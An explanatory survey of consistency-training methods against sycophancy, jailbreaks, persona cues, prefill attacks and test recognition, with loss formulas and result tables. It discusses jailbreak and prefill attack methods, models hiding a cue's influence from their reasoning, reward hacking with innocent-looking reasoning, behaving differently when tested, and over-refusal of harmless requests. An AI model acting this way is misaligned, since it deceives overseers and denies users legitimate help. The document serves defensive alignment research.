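BCT only raises the probability of the cue-free answer. DPO also lowers the probability of the answer that the model currently gives to the cued prompt. For a cued prompt x, a cue-free answer y⁺ and a cued answer y⁻, the standard loss is

−ln σ( β · [ ln( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where p is the model being trained, p₀ is the frozen model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss holds the model near its starting point.

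With enough sampled pairs, the distribution that minimises this loss is proportional to

p₀(y | cued) · [ p₀(y | cue-free) / p₀(y | cued) ]^(1/β)

If β is 1, this is exactly the cue-free distribution. If β is smaller, the minimum overshoots it. In the earlier example, option B had a probability of 0.15 without the cue and 0.60 with it. At β = 0.5, the minimum gives B a probability of 0.02 and A a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for A without the cue. At β = 0.1, a common setting, B's probability is close to zero. Real training stops well before the minimum but moves toward it, so DPO can make a model less likely to give the user's answer than if the user had said nothing.

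DPO's results were erratic. It outperformed the other methods on the smallest Gemma model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic, reducing its resistance from 86.0% to 73.0%. Irpan and colleagues give no reason. One possible explanation is that Flash already resisted most suggestions, so both responses in many pairs chose the same option, and DPO was training the model to prefer one of two texts that differed only in wording.

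### Jailbreaks and the cost in refusals

For jailbreaks, the cue-free prompt is a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. The cued prompt puts the same request in a role-play, adds text before or after it, or hides it in a long list of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues kept the cases in which the cued prompt got the model to comply, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained each model to answer the cued prompt with the refusal it had given to the plain request.

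They measured attack success on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They also checked how often the models answered harmless requests that look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent, were:

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
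|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Stale targets | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which it had almost always answered before training. The two sets of harmless requests are small (86 and 105 prompts) and deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would notice a smaller effect.

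The training data probably explain much of this. In the sycophancy experiments the target answer differed from question to question, so the model still had to work out each answer. Here every target was a refusal, so a model could fit the examples equally well by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak or by ignoring the wrapper and responding to the request inside it. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. They also report that under some training settings the model refused fewer harmless requests but lost part of the safety gain.

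### Fresh and stale targets

In BCT, the model being trained writes its own targets, so they keep up with changes in the developer's guidelines. The evidence is mixed on whether these targets also protect the model's abilities.

The sycophancy results favour fresh targets. Training on GPT-3.5's answers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. In the jailbreak experiments, the stale targets came from the previous generation of Google's models, and neither kind of target was clearly better. With stale targets, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in to more attacks than with BCT but needlessly refused fewer requests. Gemma 3 4B showed the reverse pattern. With stale targets, only 3.9% of ClearHarm attacks succeeded, compared with 33.7% with BCT, but the model answered 82% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 92% with BCT.

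Irpan and colleagues suggest that answers from the previous generation of models may not have been old enough to do damage, whereas GPT-3.5 was far weaker than the models trained on its answers. It also came from another company and presumably wrote in a different style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its weakness from that of its unfamiliarity. After jailbreak training, MMLU accuracy was higher with fresh targets on all three models tested, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

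### Sampling answers during training

Even freshly generated targets stay fixed once training starts. In BCT, the model learns to continue text that the frozen model wrote without any cue. That text never includes reasoning that begins to turn towards the user's opinion, so the model gets no practice at recovering when this happens.

In on-policy consistency training, Han and colleagues instead train the model on its own answers to the cued prompt, which the frozen model scores token by token. The penalty for token t is

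ln p_trained(yₜ | cued prompt, earlier tokens) − ln p_frozen(yₜ | cue-free prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the trained model starts a sentence with "The user is confident that" and gives the word "user" a probability of 0.5. The frozen model, which is not shown the user's opinion, might give it a probability of 0.001. The penalty for that word is then ln 500 (about 6.2), while a token to which both models give the same probability has no penalty. Training therefore penalizes the model at the token where it turns to the cue. It also discourages any explicit mention of the cue, even a harmless one.

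Han and colleagues tested three models with suggestions that always named a wrong answer. The biased reasoning rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Before | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

One question asked what increases the risk of lung cancer, and the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a leading expert. After BCT, Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant trial and identified the correct answer, beta-carotene supplements, but still chose the expert's answer. The model trained on-policy cited the trial and stuck with the correct answer.

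They also trained a second model by reinforcement learning to jailbreak each defended model. Before the defensive training, 94% to 100% of these attacks succeeded. After BCT, the success rates were 17% on Qwen3-4B, 12% on Qwen3-8B and 0% on gpt-oss-20b. After on-policy training, they were 1% on Qwen3-8B and 0% on the other two. The two methods had been nearly equal on a fixed set of jailbreaks, so the difference appeared only when the attacker could adapt.

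The comparison is not entirely fair to BCT. In the sycophancy experiment, BCT trained on one answer per question, while the on-policy method sampled four per prompt. In the jailbreak experiment, BCT trained gpt-oss-20b on about 100 examples for nine passes, at ten times the learning rate of the on-policy run. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. Irpan and colleagues, who made a single pass through their data, saw no such drop, so it probably reflects those training settings more than BCT itself. On-policy training also lowered accuracy, slightly on gpt-oss-20b, to 88.4%, and from 80.8% to 59.2% on Qwen3-8B, about as far as with BCT.

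Sampling during training is also slower. The on-policy sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, compared with 2.5 hours for fine-tuning on fixed answers. Both methods depend on a frozen model that behaves well without the cue, so a model that is already sycophantic provides a poor target.

### Other cues

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used BCT against cues less like a user's opinion. One was a list of harmless biographical facts about Hitler, which can lead a model to adopt his persona and views. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 prompts containing such facts, paired with the answers it gave without them. Afterwards, the model no longer took on any of 44 personas, 43 of which had not appeared in training.

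Another cue was a system prompt from the model's own earlier training. Developers who have to fine-tune on flawed data sometimes add a system prompt that describes the flaw, so that the model links the bad behaviour to the prompt and behaves normally without it. Anyone who restores the prompt can bring the behaviour back. Gautam and colleagues trained three such models to answer with the prompt as they did without it, and misaligned answers fell to nearly zero.

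BCT can reduce one problem while making another worse. Gemma models write increasingly distressed responses when a user keeps rejecting their answers, and BCT nearly eliminated this in Gemma 3 27B. But the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on the model rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training on jailbreaks cut the influence of user suggestions by 58%, but ClearHarm attacks succeeded as often as before (51%), whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced their success rate from 76% to 11% on the same model.

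Some cues can't be removed without removing the subject of the request, so there is no cue-free answer to train on. If a user asks for a criticism of Christianity, deleting the religion leaves nothing to criticise, and the only useful comparison is with a similar request about Islam. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models often treat such pairs unequally, for instance by refusing one request or answering it with more caveats. They replaced the cue-free target with a reward from a judge model. For each topic the judge has a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample response, and it gives the highest reward to a response midway between them.

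Rewarding balance alone would favour a model that hedges on everything, so the judge also scores how helpful each response is. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a balanced but evasive response gets a low reward. On a second set of prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness. After training on about 1,000 prompts across both sets, Qwen3-14B's score for even-handed wording rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness across both sides rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the commercial models, none of which had this training, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On a separate test of whether a model helps both sides equally, Qwen3-14B improved from 82% to 98%.

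The target in this method comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than the model being trained. Gemini wrote the sample responses and also served as the judge. If its left-leaning samples are more extreme than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint shifts to the left, and the trained model learns to treat that position as neutral.

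## Matching internal states instead of answers

BCT trains only a model's output, so the user's opinion can still affect the computation as long as the answer stays the same. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, trains the computation itself to be the same with and without the cue.

### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers (2,560 in Gemma 3 4B), and every layer adds to their values. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer are the token's activations. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, using weights that determine how much each one contributes. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's numbers separately.

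Attention lets a token use information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. If a prompt opens with "I think it is B", the opinion can affect the activations of every token in the question that follows. An opinion placed after the question does not change the question's activations.

### Copying in cue-free activations

In activation patching, researchers save activations from one prompt and write them over the corresponding activations while the model processes another. To test whether this could make a model less sycophantic, Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on MMLU questions with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and patched in activations from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

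When all the layers were patched, the model avoided the suggestion about as often as it could. Without a suggestion, it answers 61% of the questions correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one by mistake 13% of the time, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. When the researchers patched only one layer, the model avoided the suggestion 65% of the time, so they concluded that matching all the layers is better.

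It is not entirely clear which tokens they patched. Their description mentions every token in the prompt, but their diagram shows only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Patching every token would be almost the same as running the cue-free prompt, so the improvement would be close to guaranteed. The experiment is more informative if they patched only the shared ending.

Patching requires the cue-free prompt at run time, so it is not a practical defence. ACT trains the model to produce the cue-free activations itself, even when the prompt contains the cue.

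### The ACT loss

For one pair of prompts, the loss is

average over l and t of ‖ h_trained(l, t, cued prompt) − h_frozen(l, t, cue-free prompt) ‖²

Here h(l, t, prompt) is the residual stream at layer l and token t. The double bars with the exponent mean the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The frozen model's activations are fixed targets, so training can only change the activations on the cued prompt. The loss uses no responses, so the developer does not have to generate any.

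The average covers every layer, but only the tokens in the longest ending the two prompts share. For example, if the cued prompt is "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", the shared ending is "What is 2+2?", and the tokens of the opinion have no counterpart in the other prompt. Irpan and colleagues first tried training on all token positions, but this made the model's behaviour unstable.

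If the opinion comes last, the shared ending shrinks to the few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's reply. The loss can still have an effect, because the model begins its answer from those tokens, but it applies to far fewer of them. Irpan and colleagues note that this makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end. When Gupta and colleagues trained with the cue at the front and then moved it to the very end, ACT removed less than a tenth of the cue's effect.

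Even a loss of zero would not guarantee that the cue had no influence, because the loss does not constrain the cue's own activations, and the response tokens can attend to them directly.

### ACT compared with BCT

On sycophancy, ACT and BCT had similar rates of avoiding the suggested answer, within 2.5 points of each other on each of the five models that Irpan and colleagues tested. ACT raised Gemma 2 2B's rate from 48.9% to 64.0%, about two fifths of the improvement from patching. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate only from 86.0% to 86.7%, and that model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 2.5 points.

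BCT was much better at stopping jailbreaks. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over ClearHarm and WildguardTest. The second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, averaged over XSTest and WildJailbreak.

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | 19.4 / 81.6 | 9.5 / 79.8 |
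| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | 19.1 / 85.4 | 10.5 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 57.8 / 94.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 47.5 / 97.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 38.1 / 88.3 | 5.7 / 75.5 |

ACT caused fewer needless refusals, perhaps partly because it changed the models less. That can't be the whole explanation, since on Gemma 2 27B it stopped two thirds of the successful attacks without increasing needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT trains the model to detect a narrower range of unsafe requests, so it misses many jailbreaks but rarely mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

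Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to refuse outright after BCT, while after ACT it more often played the role it had been given but withheld the dangerous information. When a jailbreak asked it to be a boastful expert and explain how to extract a drug ingredient, the ACT-trained model stayed in character and lectured the reader on the legal and medical risks.

The two methods also change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. ACT barely lowered the BCT loss, and BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to give its cue-free answer without returning to its cue-free internal state.

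This suggested that the methods might complement each other, but using both on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same result as BCT alone: 6.6% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests. ACT works best with a very small weight (0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT), so BCT may have dominated the combined training. In a post about the paper, its authors recommend BCT overall because it is simpler to use.

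### Matching attention or MLP activations

Gautam and colleagues added two methods that match other parts of the computation. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how a token distributes its attention over the prompt with and without the cue. The intention is to stop the cue from drawing attention away from the question. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights, P and Q:

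JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when a token has zero probability under one distribution but not the other.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares two activation vectors inside each MLP. Its loss is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it depends on their direction, not their size. Gautam and colleagues froze the MLPs and trained only the attention weights, so the model could match the activations only by changing the information attention passed to the MLPs.

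These two methods and ACT proved closely related. On Gemma 3 4B, training with any one of them also lowered the losses of the other two. All three shifted the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different direction. The similarity may be why combining two of the internal methods, either by alternating them or by using one after the other, rarely improved on the better of the two.

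### Results on different threats

Gautam and colleagues compared the methods on sycophancy, jailbreaks and four other threats. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every row. The first row shows how much of a suggested wrong answer's original influence remained after training. A dash means the paper gives no clear figure for the method on its own.

| Threat | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
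|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested wrong answers, influence remaining (five models) | 100 | 78 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeed (five models) | 35 | 36 | – | 27 | 37 |
| Harmful personas adopted after 32 biographical facts | 93 | 0 | 39 | 49 | 0 |
| Prefilled answers, added compliance (Llama 3.1 8B) | 52 | 0 | 50 | 46 | – |
| Highly distressed replies after 20 rejections | 62 | 0 | 90 | 85 | 89 |
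| Misaligned answers when a training-time prompt returns | 29–40 | near 0 | – | – | – |

The internal methods nearly eliminated the influence of suggested answers. On jailbreaks, only AttCT helped on average, and its effect varied widely between models. AttCT halved the jailbreak success rate on both Gemma models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training.

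ACT gave uneven protection against biographical facts that lead a model to answer as someone else. The model no longer identified as Hitler, but it still identified as Attila every time and as Genghis Khan 83% of the time. MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona, but it also lowered a judge's alignment score from 90 to 60 on prompts about harmless figures such as Einstein. The score was exactly 60 for all 20 harmless figures, which suggests the model was giving much the same answer each time.

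A prefill attack exploits services that let a user write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial". Internal matching has no difference to train on, because the injected words come after the prompt and each token attends only to earlier ones, so every prompt token has the same activations with and without the attack. BCT can work because its loss applies to the reply. At each position in the injected text, Gautam and colleagues trained the model to predict the first token of the reply it would have given without the attack. They also included some ordinary examples of refusals, so the cue-free targets may not account for all of the benefit.

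On Gemma 3 27B, ACT increased the added compliance from 36% to 80%. A loss that is zero from the start cannot explain this increase, so something else in the training run must have changed the model.

The frustration threat comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which reduced highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% using 280 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Gautam and colleagues had users reject Gemma 3 27B's answers 20 times in a row. The cue is the whole conversation, and the cue-free prompt is only the opening question, so most of the tokens that the internal methods tried to match had no real counterpart. Distress increased with these methods, but a control model trained on ordinary instructions also became more distressed, with a rate of 78%, so the methods did not cause all of the increase.

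They tested only BCT on misalignment that returns when a prompt used in training is present. BCT worked on that prompt and on most paraphrases of it, whereas further training on ordinary instructions removed only part of the misalignment.

In their summary, they suggest matching internal states when the cue surrounds text that also appears in the cue-free prompt, and BCT when the problem develops during the response.

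### Training on one threat and testing on another

Gautam and colleagues also tested three of the trained Gemma 3 27B models on threats they had not been trained on. BCT on jailbreaks lowered the average frustration score on maths puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81 on a ten-point scale. MLPCT on sycophancy raised the score to 5.91.

Prefill attacks became less effective on all three models, with added compliance falling from 52% to between 34% and 40%. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the threats. But the three models had learned quite different things, and the comparison had no control for ordinary fine-tuning, so the cause could be more general.

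The paper's most striking example of harmful transfer, the rise in successful ClearHarm attacks from 49% to 87% after BCT against frustration, is uncertain because the appendix contradicts it. The appendix gives the same two numbers as the shares of harmful requests that the model refused, which would be a large improvement.

The persona tests are a clearer example. After BCT against frustration, the model's average alignment score rose from 53 to 63 when the biographical facts came before the question, but fell from 78 to 48 when they came after it. Gautam and colleagues think training the model to respond calmly to objections also made it more likely to follow a request to role-play.

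### ACT on reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. BCT has to train on all of that text, whereas ACT needs only the prompt. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared the two methods on five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Their jailbreaks rewrote the whole request, so the cued and cue-free prompts shared only about six formatting tokens at the end. ACT matched the activations on those tokens alone. The researchers also trained on ordinary requests to keep the model's behaviour on them unchanged.

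They tested the defences by using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one of 40 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Undefended | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 |

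This reverses the earlier result on jailbreaks, though the comparison somewhat favours ACT because Shah and colleagues tuned several of its settings for each model but used nearly the same BCT settings for every model. ACT also harmed general ability more, lowering MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for BCT.

In another test, the researchers replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that ended in favor of complying with the jailbreak. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models often complied. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers then added the first sentence of a compliant answer after the reasoning, and the ACT model refused all 82 requests.

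This looks like a prefill attack, and ACT didn't help against those in Gautam and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because of the training data. Gautam and colleagues trained on pairs that differed only in the prefill, so the activations in the prompt were already identical. Shah and colleagues trained on jailbreaks in the prompt, which gave ACT something to correct there. Later tokens can attend to the corrected activations, even when someone else has written the reasoning in between.

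### Does internal matching remove more of the cue's influence?

Matching activations (ACT) can work better than matching text (BCT), but the evidence does not support a general ranking. The strongest evidence for ACT is that models trained with it kept refusing after Shah and colleagues replaced their reasoning. On suggested answers, the results conflict. In the experiments of Gautam and colleagues, BCT left 78% of the cue's influence and ACT only 4%. But BCT had worked far better for Chua and colleagues, and when Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, BCT removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's effect and ACT about half. On Llama 3.1 8B, BCT removed the least. Such large differences between studies suggest that the model and the training settings matter at least as much as whether the loss applies to activations or text.

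Training that nearly eliminates the effect of one cue may also leave the effect of a similar cue largely intact. Gautam and colleagues gave the same five models a separate sycophancy test covering politics, philosophy and AI research, in which a model that ignored the user's views would agree with them 50% of the time. The models agreed 90% of the time before ACT and 80% after it, even though ACT had nearly eliminated the effect of suggested answers in multiple-choice questions.

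## Matching answer rates so that the model can still mention the cue

BCT takes its targets from the model's responses to cue-free prompts, so the targets never include a remark such as "the user thinks it is B, but I should check". Fine-tuning on them trains the model not to let the user's opinion influence its answer, but also not to mention that opinion in its explanation. The model can learn to stop mentioning the opinion while the opinion still sways its answer.

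The model may even learn to stay silent about the cue more easily than it learns to change its answers. If the cue would change the model's answer on 35 of 100 training questions, only those 35 examples train it to choose a different option, while all 100 train it not to mention the cue.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this outcome "obfuscation" in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It matters because developers read a model's reasoning, often with the help of a second model, to find out why the first model did something. They can't see a cue's influence if the reasoning never mentions the cue, as in the oil-spill example.

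To avoid this, Imran and colleagues developed rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). It trains the model to choose the cued option equally often with and without the cue, and does not directly constrain the rest of the response.

### Measuring influence and silence

Imran and colleagues sample one response to each question with the cue and one without it. Let b be 1 if the response to the cued prompt chooses the cued option and 0 otherwise, and let u be the same for the response to the cue-free prompt. Over n questions, the switch rate is

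(1/n) · Σ max(0, b − u)

The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model chose the cued option only when the cue was present. Switches in the opposite direction are counted separately. If the cue moves 30 out of 100 answers to the cued option and 10 away from it, the switch rate is 30%. The biased reasoning rate that Chua and colleagues used would be 20%, because it subtracts the switches away from the cued option from the switches toward it.

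The verbalisation rate is the share of responses that mention the cue, among those where the answer switched to the cued option. If 12 of the 30 responses in the example mention it, the rate is 40%. The rate counts only switched answers because there is no influence to report when the model ignores the cue. A lower rate after training suggests that the model has become less likely to mention cues that still influence it.

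A response counts as mentioning the cue if it contains any text that would make no sense without the cue. This includes indirect references that a reader unaware of the cue might miss, so the mention rate probably overstates how often a real monitor would notice the cue's influence.

### How RMCT works

1. Sample many responses to a question with the cue, and equally many without it. Imran and colleagues used 128 of each.
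2. Calculate the share of responses that choose the cued option in each set. Call these shares p_cued and p_free.
3. Give every response to the cued prompt the reward −(p_cued − p_free) · (T − p_cued), where T is 1 if the response chose the cued option and 0 if it did not.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make responses with higher rewards more likely. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a fixed earlier version of itself.

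Suppose the model chooses the cued option in 8 of 20 responses when the cue is present and 1 of 20 when it is absent. The rates are 0.40 and 0.05, so the gap is 0.35. Each of the 8 responses gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and each of the other 12 gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. The rewards add up to zero, but the training still moves probability away from the cued option.

The table shows how the rewards change as the cued rate falls.

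| Rate with the cue | Rate without it | Reward for the cued option | Reward for any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.210 | +0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.029 | −0.001 |

The last row shows that if the model starts to avoid the cued option, the reward changes sign and pushes the rate of choosing that option back up. The method therefore should not teach a model to contradict the user, which preference training can do when it overshoots. The reward gives an estimate of the direction that shrinks the squared gap (p_cued − p_free)² fastest.

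The estimate's accuracy depends on how precisely the two rates are measured. With 128 samples, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 8 samples, the standard error would be about 17 points, and training would often respond to gaps between the two rates that were only noise.

The reward does not depend on the reasoning. A response that discusses the user's opinion, rejects it and chooses A gets the same reward as one that chooses A without mentioning the opinion.

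Unlike BCT, which takes its target from a frozen model, RMCT measures p_free on the model as it trains, so the target can drift. Imran and colleagues describe an optional second reward that holds the cue-free rate at its original value. They did not use it because the cued option in their data was a randomly chosen wrong answer, which the model could not tell from the other wrong answers given only the cue-free prompt.

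Answer rates can still match because the model favours one answer letter regardless of the question. Gupta and colleagues found that a Gemma model trained with RMCT answered D on 54% of cue-free questions.

### Results on two models

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a single cue. The prompt included a short argument for a wrong option, written by another model and presented as something the user had read. The training questions came from two sets of fairly easy logic and common-sense problems. The researchers then tested the models with six cues, five of which were not used in training, on much harder, expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

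The table compares each trained model with the original. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant in the direction that the method's critics or supporters would expect.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT-OSS, BCT | GPT-OSS, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, trained cue | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Switch rate, average of five new cues | Lower | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
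| Verbalisation rate, trained cue | Lower | No clear change | Lower | Lower |
| Verbalisation rate, average of five new cues | Lower | No clear change | Lower | Higher |

BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the new cues, the two methods were about equally effective for Llama, but only RMCT helped GPT-OSS on average. BCT made GPT-OSS more likely to stick with a wrong answer planted in its own earlier turn. This was the only one of the six cues with more than one conversation turn.

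More importantly, after BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often when it had changed their answer, even for cues they had not seen in training. RMCT did not significantly reduce the verbalisation rate for any new cue on either model.

Imran and colleagues trained control models on pairs in which both prompts were cue-free. The BCT control mentioned cues about as often as the original model, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop in cue mentions after BCT. Accuracy does not explain the difference either. On cue-free questions, Llama scored 13% before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after RMCT, while GPT-OSS scored 11%, 14% and 10%. These differences were within the margin of error.

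Even with RMCT, GPT-OSS became less likely to mention the cue it was trained on. In another experiment, which trained on wrongly labelled examples as well as arguments, RMCT also reduced mentions, though much less than BCT did.

### Could the fall in mentions be an artefact?

The verbalisation rate is calculated over a different set of responses before and after training, which makes a fall in the rate harder to interpret. Some answers also switch by chance, because the model samples each response separately. A model that chose a given option 20% of the time regardless of the prompt would still appear to switch to that option on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions.

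Suppose a model switches its answer on 40 questions, 10 of them by chance. It mentions the cue in 24 of the 30 responses where the cue mattered and in none of the others, so its verbalisation rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Training then removes the cue's influence on 20 of those 30 questions. If the model is just as open about the cue on the remaining 10, it mentions it in 8 of them. The rate is now 8 out of 20, or 40%, although the model has not learned to hide anything.

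This could account for part of the fall in mentions after BCT, especially on the trained cue, where BCT reduced the cue's influence the most. It doesn't explain Llama's results on the new cues well, because both methods reduced switching there by about the same amount but only BCT reduced mentions.

Google has reported a similar effect from more direct pressure. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's safety report which adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. According to the same passage, mentions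 stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process.

BCT contains no explicit penalty for mentioning a cue, but its cue-free targets put similar pressure on the reasoning.

### How a reward for answers can still affect the reasoning

RMCT can discourage mentions indirectly if they are correlated with the answer. Return to the example with 20 responses to the cued prompt, 8 of which choose the cued option. Suppose 6 of those 8 mention the cue, compared with 3 of the other 12. The average reward is then

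(6 × −0.21 + 3 × 0.14) / 9 ≈ −0.09

for responses that mention the cue, and about +0.08 for those that don't. Training would make mentions less likely, although the reward never looks at them. If half the responses in each group mentioned the cue, both averages would be zero and this pressure would disappear.

This kind of correlation may be why GPT-OSS came to mention its trained cue less often. Imran and colleagues warn that the reward cannot separate two behaviours that nearly always occur together. They also cite a 2025 study by Drori and colleagues, which found that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning look safer than it is. One reason is that a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning.

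The KL penalty may affect openness too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. When training included a KL penalty, the models cheated while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The penalty plausibly kept their reasoning close to that of the original model, which had no cheating to discuss because it did not cheat.

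In RMCT, the same mechanism could favour openness, because the original model sometimes mentions the cue when it reads the cued prompt, and a penalty for moving away from its usual text would help preserve those mentions. Imran and colleagues did not test RMCT without the penalty, so their results do not show how much of the openness comes from rewarding only the answer.

A developer who wants more openness could add a reward for mentioning the cue. This is easy to combine with RMCT because each response's rewards are added together, but it trades off against the consistency reward. It could also teach a model to mention every cue as a formality, in which case a reader could infer little from the mention about whether the cue had mattered.

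### Costs and limits

RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It significantly reduced switching after training on 64 questions, whereas BCT needed about 2,000. For those 64 questions, the model had to write 64 × 2 × 128 = 16,384 responses. BCT used 2,048 cued examples and 2,048 ordinary instructions, so RMCT took roughly four times as much computation. Since neither method needs correct labels, extra questions are often easy to get, and in those cases computation is the larger burden.

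RMCT also needs a reliable way to classify outcomes. A program can easily read the letter at the end of a multiple-choice answer. Classifying whether an AI agent took an improper shortcut is much harder, and any classification errors become errors in the reward.

The evidence comes from two fairly small models and multiple-choice questions. BCT reduced sycophancy less in these experiments than in Chua and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the test questions were much harder than the training questions. Gupta and colleagues report that RMCT also transferred best to new cues in a later comparison of four methods, although much of its advantage on Gemma came from the preference for D.

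### Signs of a test as the cue

Developers put models in artificial situations to test whether they would misbehave. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the results misleading. Developers can therefore treat signs of a test as a cue. Imran and colleagues developed RMCT with this problem in mind.

Some tests may have no version that doesn't look like a test. If a developer deletes the sentence "This is an evaluation", the invented company, the unusually tidy files and the password left in plain sight still look artificial. A model can combine many such details to recognize the test, and rewriting all of them would produce a different task. Real user requests don't solve the problem, because they rarely contain the situation the developer wants to test.

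RMCT can work with prompts that differ in how much they look like tests. It compares how often an outcome occurs, so the prompts do not have to share the same text, and none has to be completely free of the cue. A developer could vary the wording of a task, the tools available or how realistic the files look.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut 20% of the time on the version that looks most like ordinary use, 8% on an intermediate version and 2% on the one that looks most like a test. The developer can choose the target in several ways:

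| Reference | Target rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The version most like ordinary use | 20% |
| The mean of all three | 10% |
| The lowest of the three | 2% |

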